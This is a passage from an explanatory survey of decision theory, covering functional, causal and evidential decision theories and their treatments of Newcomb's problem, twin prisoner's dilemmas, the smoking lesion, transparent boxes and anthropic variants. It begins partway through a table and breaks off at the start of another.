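| 669,186 | 669,168 | $25 | under 10 cents |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | $25 | under 10 cents |

If she priced the tickets from a graph of physical causes alone, she would pay $50 for the two tickets on a mismatch and almost certainly lose all of it. She would also sell each of the other tickets for half its value. Adding a node for the answer corrects all four prices, because the probability of any pair of displays becomes:

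p(answer) × p(Mongolia's screen | answer) × p(Neptune's screen | answer)

If both screens show 669,186, this is 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 50%. If they show different numbers, one of the last two factors is 0, or slightly above 0 if the calculators can malfunction.

Yudkowsky calls the inspector's remaining doubt logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the output of a computation whose rules and inputs one knows. She could reduce it by doing the multiplication, but not by inspecting the transistors further. Once she had multiplied, she could forecast both screens without the node. The argument therefore supports using the node for reasoners who have not finished calculating, including anyone who is still deciding.

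### From the calculators to one's own choice

Yudkowsky then applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is a program that has read its own source code. It knows that the predictor has a copy of this code and plans to run it, but it does not yet know what it will choose. Neither its act nor the forecast causes the other, and it already knows their common physical causes. By the rule, act and forecast should be independent, yet the program knows that they almost always match. Yudkowsky concludes that they have a common parent the program has not observed, which is the result of its own decision computation. He invites anyone who disagrees to draw another causal graph that fits the same facts.

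A human agent can more easily reject this argument. She has not inspected her own brain, so an unobserved physical cause, such as the predisposition in CDT's graph, can explain why her act matches the forecast. The argument shows only that an agent who knows her own workings completely must include the node.

Even a graph that contains the node allows surgery elsewhere, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to intervene on the output. Comparing the possible points of intervention supplies one:

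1. **Setting the act.** This cuts the arrow from the output to the act. The forecast still depends on the output, so it stays as it was, and the agent gets CDT's answer.
2. **Setting a shared physical cause.** If the agent and the predictor's model of her both derive from her predisposition, changing the predisposition changes both. But systems can compute the same function without having a shared origin that explains the match. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. In the same way, two species could independently arrive at the same way of making decisions. If a member of each played the prisoner's dilemma, no change to the origins of one player's reasoning would alter the other's choice.
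3. **Setting the output.** This changes the behaviour of every system that computes the function, whatever its history.

Yudkowsky and Soares also considered and rejected having the agent suppose that she uses a different decision function.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They define FDT by analogy with CDT, replacing causal dependence with subjunctive dependence. When an FDT agent supposes a different output of her decision function, she therefore also changes whatever subjunctively depends on it and holds everything else fixed.

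In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have made the Tokyo one green.

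The definition refers to a function as if it were an object, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that such objects exist, and neither did Yudkowsky in his earlier paper. FDT requires only that the agent's suppositions change the right things together.

### The recipe and the formula

Yudkowsky summarised his earlier theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In one sentence, an agent should choose as though she controls the output of the abstract computation she implements, including its output in every other instance and simulation. The procedure has three steps:

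1. Represent the world as a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations.
2. Condition on the known starting state of one's own decision computation, including one's beliefs and goals, so that one has already taken account of any outside influence on them.
3. For each available act, set the node for the computation's output to that act, work out the expected utility of what follows, and choose the act with the highest result.

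Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule in the same notation as CDT's:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. In FDT's version, G also has arrows from the outputs of functions to physical events. FDT(P, G, x) appears twice in the second rule, with a different meaning each time. On the left it is the act the agent chooses. Inside the do-operation it names a variable in her model. Yudkowsky and Soares mark this second use by underlining the arguments.

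CDT conditions on the observation and sets ACT, while FDT uses the observation to pick out which output node to set. EDT, CDT and FDT assign an act the same expected value if, apart from the output of the agent's own decision function, the act is correlated only with things it causes. For example, an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, with nobody predicting her choice, gets $100 under all three.

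### How a model can contain its own output

FDT's rule looks circular because the agent's model has to contain a variable whose name describes the model itself. If this required the model to contain a full copy of itself, that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, solves this problem. The theorem shows how to construct a program that can obtain and use a complete description of itself, through a technique programmers call quining.

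An English sentence can illustrate the trick:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction reproduces the entire line. The line contains half of itself in quotation marks and a rule for rebuilding the whole. An agent's model can likewise contain a finite recipe for constructing its own description.

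The agent can also include the variable without knowing its value. The inspector had a node for 678 × 987 before she knew the product, and an agent can likewise have a node for her decision before she makes it.

A second regress could arise when she evaluates her options. To find out what she would get by taking box B alone, she needs to know what the predictor forecast. The forecast depends on her output, and her output depends on the evaluation she is trying to complete. The do-operation stops this regress by setting the output to "B alone" directly. She can then work out the forecast and the contents of the box without running her own decision procedure again.

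Surgery on the output node also prevents a bad inference that Drescher had described. Imagine an agent who can choose among several numbered acts, each worth its number. She has found that act 7 is worth 7, and she now supposes that she chooses act 6. Since she knows that she always picks the most valuable act, she infers that act 6 must be worth at least 7, when it is actually worth 6. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky replies that TDT cuts the link between the output and the considerations that normally produce it, so supposing that the computation returns act 6 implies nothing about what act 6 is worth.

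### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the FDT node to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. Under do(FDT = B alone), the agent takes box B and the predictor has probably filled it, so the expected value is $990,000. Under do(FDT = both), she takes both boxes and the predictor has probably left B empty, so the expected value is $11,000. FDT therefore recommends taking box B alone. The two expected values are also the average winnings of agents who make each choice.

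A natural objection is that an FDT agent who understands her own theory knows she will take only B, so she can be 99% sure that B is full and might as well take the extra $1,000. The table below shows how each theory evaluates her options at this level of confidence.

| Supposition | Chance that box B is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| do(ACT = B alone) | 99% | $990,000 |
| do(ACT = both) | 99% | $991,000 |
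| do(FDT = B alone) | 99% | $990,000 |
| do(FDT = both) | 1% | $11,000 |

The objection uses the second row. The FDT agent answers that she could take both boxes only if the FDT algorithm returned "both" on her inputs, and in that case the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it. She is confident that the box is full only because her output is "B alone", so she gives up that confidence when she supposes a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what elliptic curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem were false. Anyone who supposes this should expect other mathematical facts to differ too. Philosophers who reject reasoning from impossible suppositions will not accept the comparison.

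The agent need not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares writes that he does not think he, as a whole person, can control the past, but that his decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances, one of which may lie in the predictor's past. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can easily foresee whether someone will take one box but cannot foresee what she will draw. Omicron may well run the simple piece of reasoning that determines whether she takes one box, without having a copy of the whole person.

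The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way, with the twin's act in place of the prediction. As in the robots' game, FDT recommends cooperating because joint cooperation yields $1,000,000 and joint defection yields $1,000. The agent only needs to know that her twin is working through the same reasoning, and doesn't need to expect kindness or a promise.

If the other player's choice has nothing to do with the agent's reasoning, no arrow runs from her FDT node to his act. Defecting then gains her $1,000 whatever he does, so FDT, like CDT, recommends defecting. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a chance *s* that the other player is a twin, and that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers. Cooperating costs her $1,000 for certain and gains her *s* × $1,000,000 in expectation, so she should cooperate if *s* is above one in a thousand.

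This threshold matches the one Lewis calculated for EDT. A forecaster who runs a replica of the agent one time in a thousand and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05% of the time, the accuracy at which Lewis found that the two choices break even.

The rule sets the output of the agent's computation, which limits the cases where the rule can be expected to do well. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* devised a case in which an agent submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. The other programs all run TDT, know her program's source code and cannot rewrite themselves. Each has an even chance of meeting her program or another TDT program. Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0.

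Suppose she submits a CDT program. A TDT program that cooperates gets 5 against other TDT programs and 0 against hers, averaging 2.5, while one that defects gets 1 either way. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and her program defects and gets 6. If she had submitted a TDT program, all the programs would have cooperated and hers would have got only 5. The commenter concluded that an agent who runs TDT would do better to replace it in this game.

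Yudkowsky replied that the original theory covers problems in which the other party's behaviour follows directly from the agent's behaviour. The TDT programs in this game respond to how her program's choice depends on theirs, and that dependence differs between the two submissions. He called the game an interesting dilemma and connected it to a problem he had already listed as open. Newcomb's problem is within the theory's intended scope, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes.

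### Why FDT recommends smoking

The smoking lesion problem tests whether FDT treats every correlation as a form of control. Smoking and cancer are correlated only because the lesion leads to both. FDT still recommends smoking, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision. In FDT's graph, the output node has an arrow to the act of smoking but none to the cancer. Supposing that the agent's reasoning returns "smoke" therefore adds $1,000 to her payoff without changing her chance of cancer.

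Yudkowsky and Soares support this asymmetry with a test that a causal decision theorist can also accept. A CDT agent would accept an early commitment to take only box B, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke, even one that took effect before the cancer began to spread, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering her risk. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem therefore differ even by CDT's standards, although CDT recommends the same kind of choice in both once the agent has to act.

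The full calculation is more complicated because the lesion affects the agent's preferences, which are an input to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. This gives two possible computations, one for each set of preferences, and the graph has a node for each. The lesion determines which computation controls the act, and the agent can't tell by introspection which one she is running.

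Take the agent who in fact has the lesion. Let *p* be the chance she gives to having it, and *q* the chance that she would smoke if she had the other preferences. People with the lesion have a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, worth $10,000, and people without it have a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Her two suppositions are worth:

- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
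- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The terms in (1 − *p*) are the same in both lines because, if she does not have the lesion, the computation she is setting does not control her act. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than refraining. If she thinks she is equally likely to have the lesion or not, and *q* is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000.

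In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky instead assumes that the agent can observe her own desires. If she wants to smoke, she can already infer that she probably has the gene that replaces the lesion in his version, so her choice gives her no further evidence. He criticises CDT for choosing the right act but assigning it the wrong value, because it uses the population's average risk of cancer even though smokers in this world have a higher risk. The FDT calculation covers an agent who cannot observe her own desires, a case that TDT as he had formulated it did not cover.

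Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the problem, because if everyone in the agent's population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Their treatment still shows that FDT's verdicts depend on which arrows leave the output node. Their formula takes the graph as given, and they admit that nobody has a formal method for working out these logical arrows from observation and experiment, as Pearl has for causal arrows. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

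### How an observation selects the node

In the problems so far, the agent learned nothing about the contents of the box before choosing. Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes.

CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, because an agent who knows that box B is full gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking B alone. A predictor can easily foresee this, so agents who follow either theory usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

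FDT treats the observation as an input to the agent's decision function. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* had framed decisions in a similar way, with an agent that has access to its source code and a string of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. The same algorithm run on different inputs gives different computations, so the FDT agent's graph has one node for what her algorithm returns when she sees a full box B and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. The first node influences the prediction, the prediction determines what she sees, and what she sees determines which node controls her act.

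An agent who sees a full box sets the node for a full box. Let *q* now be the chance that she would take both boxes if she saw that B was empty.

| Output on seeing a full box | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | B is full, and she gets $1,000,000 | B is empty, and she gets *q* × $1,000 | $990,000 + *q* × $10 |
| Both | B is empty, and she gets *q* × $1,000 | B is full, and she gets $1,001,000 | $10,010 + *q* × $990 |

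The $10,010 in the last row is 0.01 × $1,001,000. The correct value of *q* is 1, because the forecast only concerned what she would do on seeing a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 in box A when she sees an empty one. Leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box is then worth $990,010 and taking it is worth $11,000, so FDT recommends leaving it.

This calculation is strange because the agent can see a full box while supposing that it is probably empty. This could not happen in CDT's graph, where everything downstream of her act lies in the future, so she cannot have observed it yet. In FDT's graph, the contents of a box that the predictor filled yesterday are downstream of the output node. If the agent set her output and also conditioned on seeing a full box, the million would be there whichever output she considered, and she would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid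 this by using the observation only to select the node. Their agent reasons that if her present train of thought ended in "both", she would probably never have had it, because the predictor would have shown her an empty box.

The problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver detects that their promises are false and leaves them in the desert.

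An FDT agent pays. *Operationalizing FDT* describes her as setting the node "Does my algorithm pay?", where the rescue is worth 1,000 units and the payment costs 1. If she sets the node to "yes", the driver saves her and she pays, so she ends up with 999. If she sets it to "no", the driver leaves her behind and she gets 0. She makes this calculation when she is already safe in the city. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, paying the driver is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the story's vivid description of the desert, or to the feeling that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved their life.

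Philosophers who favour taking both boxes agree that people who take one usually end up richer. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in 99 cases out of 100, an agent inclined to take both will see an empty box. This explains why agents who leave the $1,000 do better, but an agent facing a full box already has that advantage. She will leave the $1,000 only if she also accepts that she should evaluate her choice by supposing a different output, including a different past for the box she can see.

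## Intermediate positions that intervene on the agent's physical make-up

FDT recommends taking only box B, but it requires the agent to suppose something logically impossible and to use logical arrows that nobody knows how to derive from evidence. Several proposals have therefore tried to justify the same choice with ordinary causes. They keep the graph physical and intervene on something in the agent that produces the act, rather than on the act itself.

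### Surgery on the circuitry

*Decision theory* (Salamon, 2009) describes three designs for an agent that evaluates its options by Pearl's method. In the first, the agent sets the node for its action, which gives CDT. In the second, it sets the node for its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. In the third, it sets the node for the output of the algorithm it runs, which gives Yudkowsky's theory.

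Suppose the robot plays Newcomb's problem against an engineer who scans its chip an hour before the choice, instead of running its program on her laptop. She works out from the wiring which boxes the arm will take, and is right 99% of the time. In the robot's graph, arrows run from CIRCUITRY to the register and to the scan, which determines the forecast and the contents of box B. Under do(CIRCUITRY = one-boxing), box B is probably full and the owner can expect $990,000. Under do(CIRCUITRY = two-boxing), he can expect $11,000. The robot therefore takes box B alone. It has supposed nothing impossible, since a chip with different wiring would have produced a different scan.

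The same robot defects in the twins' game. The Lima robot has its own chip and has never scanned the one in Oslo, so no causal arrow runs from the Oslo circuitry to the Lima register. Even if the two chips match in every transistor, intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. If *q* is the chance that the Lima robot cooperates, cooperative circuitry in Oslo is worth *q* × $1,000,000 to the owner there, and defecting circuitry is worth $1,000 more.

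Salamon's example is a prisoner's dilemma against an imaginary AI called Clippy. An agent that sets its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause Clippy to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output also cooperates when it thinks Clippy is likely enough to be running the same algorithm, even if Clippy can't scan the agent.

According to a comment on Salamon's post, once an agent has taken its information into account, it must treat whichever node it sets as uncorrelated with everything that is not downstream of that node. A CDT agent must therefore ignore the correlation between its act and the forecast, and an agent that sets its innards must ignore their correlation with Clippy's innards. Even an agent that sets its algorithm's output may have to ignore the correlation with the outputs of algorithms that are merely similar.

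Another commenter imagines a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental defect that makes them answer "one box" to every question, and everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and has so far taken both boxes. The commenter expects all three designs to take both boxes. This is right for the innards design as long as the circuitry does not cause the dot, because the prediction is then not an effect of the circuitry, even if it is accurate.

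### Two binding commitments

A causal decision theorist has her own reason to care about the agent's make-up, because CDT recommends changing it when the opportunity comes early enough. Yudkowsky's two binding commitments illustrate this. Before the predictor examines her, a CDT agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000, the difference in expected winnings, to bind herself to take only box B. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even if it were free.

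In the physical graph, the forecast is downstream of her make-up, so an early change to her make-up affects it. The lesion causes her desire to smoke and, by a separate route, the cancer, so changing the desire does not affect the cancer. CDT therefore needs no logical arrows to treat predictors and lesions differently, provided the intervention comes early enough.

The test also applies to twins, with the date of copying replacing the date of the scan. Before a factory copies a program, a CDT agent who owns the first robot would bind the program to cooperate, because every copy will inherit the commitment and two cooperating robots earn their owners $1,000,000 each. After the copying, binding her own robot would not affect the others, so she would refuse to do it.

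According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They consider this a defect because they expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They also report that the philosophers Burgess and Joyce consider such inconsistency over time rational. Someone who takes this view can say that binding oneself early and choosing late are different acts with different effects. The two commitments refute the claim that CDT cannot distinguish a predictor from a lesion, but they don't show that an agent who missed the chance to bind herself should act as if she had taken it.

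### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) begins with a defence of the standard theories, which it attributes to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They suggest that if a theory leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability and not in the theory.

In their example, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time at ever shorter intervals. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking each piece adds a little value whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest, she would end up with almost 1.

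Meacham rejects the defence because giving Eve the power to bind herself puts her in a different situation with extra options. Omniscience would also help her, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice just because its followers are not omniscient. He concedes that a bad result would not count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but he constructs a theory that does avoid it without binding.

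In his "committal decision theory", an agent performs the act that she would have bound herself to perform. She compares comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem, by the formula:

value of strategy S = sum over w of c(w : S) × u(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and u and c are the agent's initial utilities and probabilities. The term c(w : S) can be read causally, as the probability that w would come about if she followed S, or evidentially, as the probability of w given that she follows S. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. David Gauthier had earlier proposed choosing the best policy instead of the best act, and Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen had defended related theories. In Meacham's version, unlike theirs, the agent needs no willpower, plans, foresight or prior commitment.

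Meacham admits that the theory has odd results. Suppose a woman enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Under the theory she should go, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. Meacham also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Nothing the agent binds herself to can influence that forecast, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. The causal reading of committal theory should give the same answer, since the agent's strategy cannot influence the forecast either.

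### The decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, still locates the choice in the agent but asks when it happens. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but came to think that an agent who complains that the problem rewards irrationality must be poor at being rational. He separates the act from the decision, by which he means the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision can come long before the act.

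He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she has formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the reward doesn't depend on whether she drinks. If she decides only at noon, the scan is over and she has no reason to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. She would rather have the $10,000 and a few hours of illness than neither, so she decides to drink, and at noon she does.

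Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with one arrow from the decision to the act and another from the decision to the forecast. A decision to take only B causes a favourable forecast, so a causal decision theorist who uses this graph takes only B. In Ellery Eells's earlier graph, an unknown factor, rather than the decision, causes the forecast, and this factor influences the act only through the decision. An agent who knows her own decision learns nothing further about the factor from her act, so Eells's graph supports taking both boxes.

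A graph that omits the decision node must still show that the act and the forecast have a common cause, so Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the forecast. He attributes this arrow to the omission of the node, though it looks like backward causation. Normally he would draw the arrow from the earlier event to the later one, but here it would point into the act. An agent evaluating her act cuts all arrows into it, so the connection would be lost.

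Three stories about smoking show why he still counts himself a causal decision theorist:

1. If smoking causes cancer, the agent should not smoke.
2. If a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, she should smoke if she wants to.
3. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, she should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

Spohn compares Newcomb's problem to the story in which the desire is harmful. All the arrows in his full graph are ordinary causal arrows, and he gives no weight to a correlation like the one between smoking and the gene. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also favors taking one box, but unlike him it adds non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

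### A variable for the rule behind the act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a general counterpart to Spohn's decision node and Salamon's circuitry. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule, such as "take B alone" or "take B alone if it is full, and otherwise take both". In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the act and another from the rule to the mechanism behind the forecast.

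MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by which nodes they intervene on or condition on. "Updateful" theories evaluate acts and condition on what the agent has observed, while "updateless" theories evaluate rules without conditioning on the observation. The theories also differ in whether they condition on the option, intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, or intervene on it in a graph with logical arrows.

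| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observation | B alone | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph, given the observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph, given the observation | B alone | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | B alone | B alone | Cooperate |
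| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule in a physical graph | B alone | B alone | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical graph | B alone | B alone | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the position closest to Salamon's innards design. It defects against a twin because physically changing the agent's rule does not change the twin's. The twins' shared source code is a common cause of both rules, since each machine compiles the code (translates it into instructions it can run). Setting the agent's rule in a physical graph amounts to changing the result of compiling the code on her machine, which cuts the arrow from the shared code to her rule. In a logical graph, the agent supposes that the code compiles differently everywhere, so her rule has an arrow to her twin's.

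The rule variable also removes a difficulty with transparent boxes. Suppose a predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent will take only B, and the agent takes only B if and only if the agent sees that it is empty. Then every forecast is wrong. If the forecast and the act depend on each other, the graph contains a loop, which Pearl's method does not allow. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by letting forecasts depend on the rule, for example on what it prescribes for a full box.

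Physical interventions also have the advantage that experimenters could in principle carry them out. To build a model for CDT, one could take agents similar to oneself, assign them acts at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and record what they receive. For updateless CDT, one would assign decision rules at random instead. Agents given a one-boxing rule before the scan would usually find the million. Nobody has yet described such an experiment for FDT's logical arrows.

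The next table shows what each supposition affects, assuming that every system works correctly and that the predictor scans the agent's circuitry before the agent acts. The last column covers systems like the alien calculators.

| What the agent supposes to be different | Does a scanning predictor's forecast change? | Does a copy from the same factory change? | Does a system that arrived at the same function independently change? |
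|---|---|---|---|
| The bit in its register, after the scan | No | No | No |
| Its circuitry, before the scan | Yes | No | No |
| The program, before the factory copies it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The output of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the physical interventions, supposing that the program was different before it was copied comes closest to FDT. But the robot did not exist then, so the supposition describes a choice its manufacturer could have made. If the other system has an independent origin, even the manufacturer's choice has no effect on it.

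### Whether the circuitry is still open to choice

When the agent chooses, the circuitry that the engineer scanned an hour ago and the contents of box B are both in the past. Her act causes neither, so under CDT she should hold both fixed. A critic can add that if she may suppose that her circuitry was different an hour ago, it is hard to see why she may not simply suppose that box B is full.

Defenders can first reply that if the agent is deterministic, her act is settled too, because her program and its input already determine which boxes she will take. So an agent who refused to suppose anything contrary to settled fact could not consider any alternative. This is correct, but it answers only the claim that the circuitry is settled. CDT holds fixed what the agent cannot causally influence, and her deliberation causes her act but cannot affect an earlier scan.

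Spohn replies that the agent decided earlier than she thinks. She may have been committed to taking one box all along, simply by being rational, and the predictor may have noticed her consistent rationality. Her deliberation before the boxes then reveals this commitment. Spohn compares it to people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they held before anyone asked them. He calls the idea of a commitment made without reflection strange and says it may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of his account of the toxin puzzle.

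This assessment seems right. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, and Spohn can fairly say that someone who plans to reconsider at noon hasn't yet decided. In Newcomb's problem, nobody asks the agent for an early decision. If her deliberation only uncovers an old commitment, advice about which boxes to take comes too late to help her. If her deliberation can still go either way, the forecast does not depend on how it ends, and she is like someone who decides at noon whether to drink the toxin.

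MacDermott and colleagues reply with the case of an agent who has made no prior commitment. She sees two full transparent boxes, realises that she would have liked to commit herself to leaving the $1,000, and leaves it. The predictor will have foreseen this reasoning with 99% probability, so agents who reason this way usually become millionaires. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. A causal decision theorist will still answer that someone who can see the million does better by taking both boxes.

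Even if it succeeds, the reply makes it odd to intervene only on the agent's circuitry. She can't justify supposing that her circuitry was different an hour ago by saying that she is causing the difference now. She can say that her present reasoning and the scanned circuitry must agree because they settle the same question. But the same is true of her reasoning and her twin's, although neither physically affects the other. If this kind of agreement justifies her in supposing a different scan, she needs a further reason to hold her twin's choice fixed.

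## Intermediate positions that change what the agent is uncertain about

Functional decision theory makes the twin's choice vary with the agent's own, but only if the agent supposes that a false mathematical statement is true. Other proposals aim for a similar result using ordinary uncertainty. An agent may not know which of several runs of her program she is, which program she runs, or whether the past has already settled what she will do. She can consider different answers to each question without contradicting arithmetic.

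### Being unsure which copy one is

Suppose the robot plays Newcomb's problem against the engineer, who predicts its choice by running its program on her laptop with the same input the robot will receive. Nothing in the input distinguishes the laptop's run from the robot's. A robot that considers a change in "this register" therefore can't tell whether the register is the one that moves the arm or the one that produces the prediction. If the register is in the laptop, changing it would change the contents of box B.

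Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, applied this idea to people. He argued that the only plausible way to predict such a choice accurately is to measure the participant's brain and simulate it, which is far beyond our present ability. On a functionalist view, which ties consciousness to the functions a system carries out, the simulation is another conscious being, so the participant cannot know that she is not the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

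Whether the agent is the real person or the simulation is a question of self-locating belief, a belief about which of several similar observers one is. Let *c* be her confidence that she is the simulation, and suppose she wants the real person to end up with as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is.

- If she is the simulation, taking only box B adds $1,000,000 to the real person's winnings, whatever the real person then does about box A.
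- If she is the real person, taking only box B costs $1,000.

Taking only B is better when *c* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *c*) × $1,000, that is, when *c* is above about 0.001. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, taking only B is worth $499,500 more than taking both (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

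The agent reaches this answer with CDT. She supposes a different act in one place and holds everything else fixed, but she is unsure whether that place is the forecast or the real act. Cooper and colleagues point out that she influences only one of the two, whereas an FDT agent, who sets the output of her computation, changes both. With a perfect forecast, the FDT agent therefore calculates a difference of $999,000 between her options, twice what the CDT agent calculates.

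The argument also covers transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, and the simulation is always accurate. An agent who expects to take both should infer, on seeing a full box B, that she is the simulation, because the real version of her will find it empty. Taking only B is then worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If she expects to take only B, she is as likely to be the real person as the simulation, and taking only B is worth $499,500 more. She therefore takes only B in either case. Unlike an FDT agent, she doesn't have to suppose that a box she can see is full is probably empty, only that the box may not be real.

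### Less reliable predictors

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor flips a coin. On heads, she fills box B at random, and on tails, she simulates the agent and acts on the result. Agents who take only B average $750,000, and agents who take both average $251,000.

It is now controversial how confident the agent should be that she is the simulation. The question has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Halfers" hold that the sleeper learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so the chance of tails is still 1/2 and the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count how many agents to expect in each position. The expected number is 1/2 in all three positions (the real agent after heads,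 the real agent after tails, and the simulation), so the agent has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation.

Both figures are far above 0.001, so halfers and thirders alike take only B. They disagree if box A holds $400,000. The thirder compares 1/3 × $1,000,000 with 2/3 × $400,000 and takes only B. The halfer compares 1/4 × $1,000,000 with 3/4 × $400,000 and takes both. Agents who take only B still average $750,000, while those who take both now average $650,000, so the halfer does worse. Thirding gives the right weights because the simulation appears half as often as the real agent.

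### What Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

Thirding works in this example because the predictor either copies the agent exactly or ignores her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can do as well when the dependence is more complicated. They describe the dependence with a function F, where the other party cooperates with probability F(*p*) if the agent cooperates with probability *p*. For an exact copy, F(*p*) = *p*.

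Two definitions are needed to state their results. The best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff given that the agent has it, so they use EDT's standard to measure success. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in departing from it. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown in 1997 that with exact copies and thirding, every best policy is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend this to other kinds of dependence:

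| Kind of dependence | Result |
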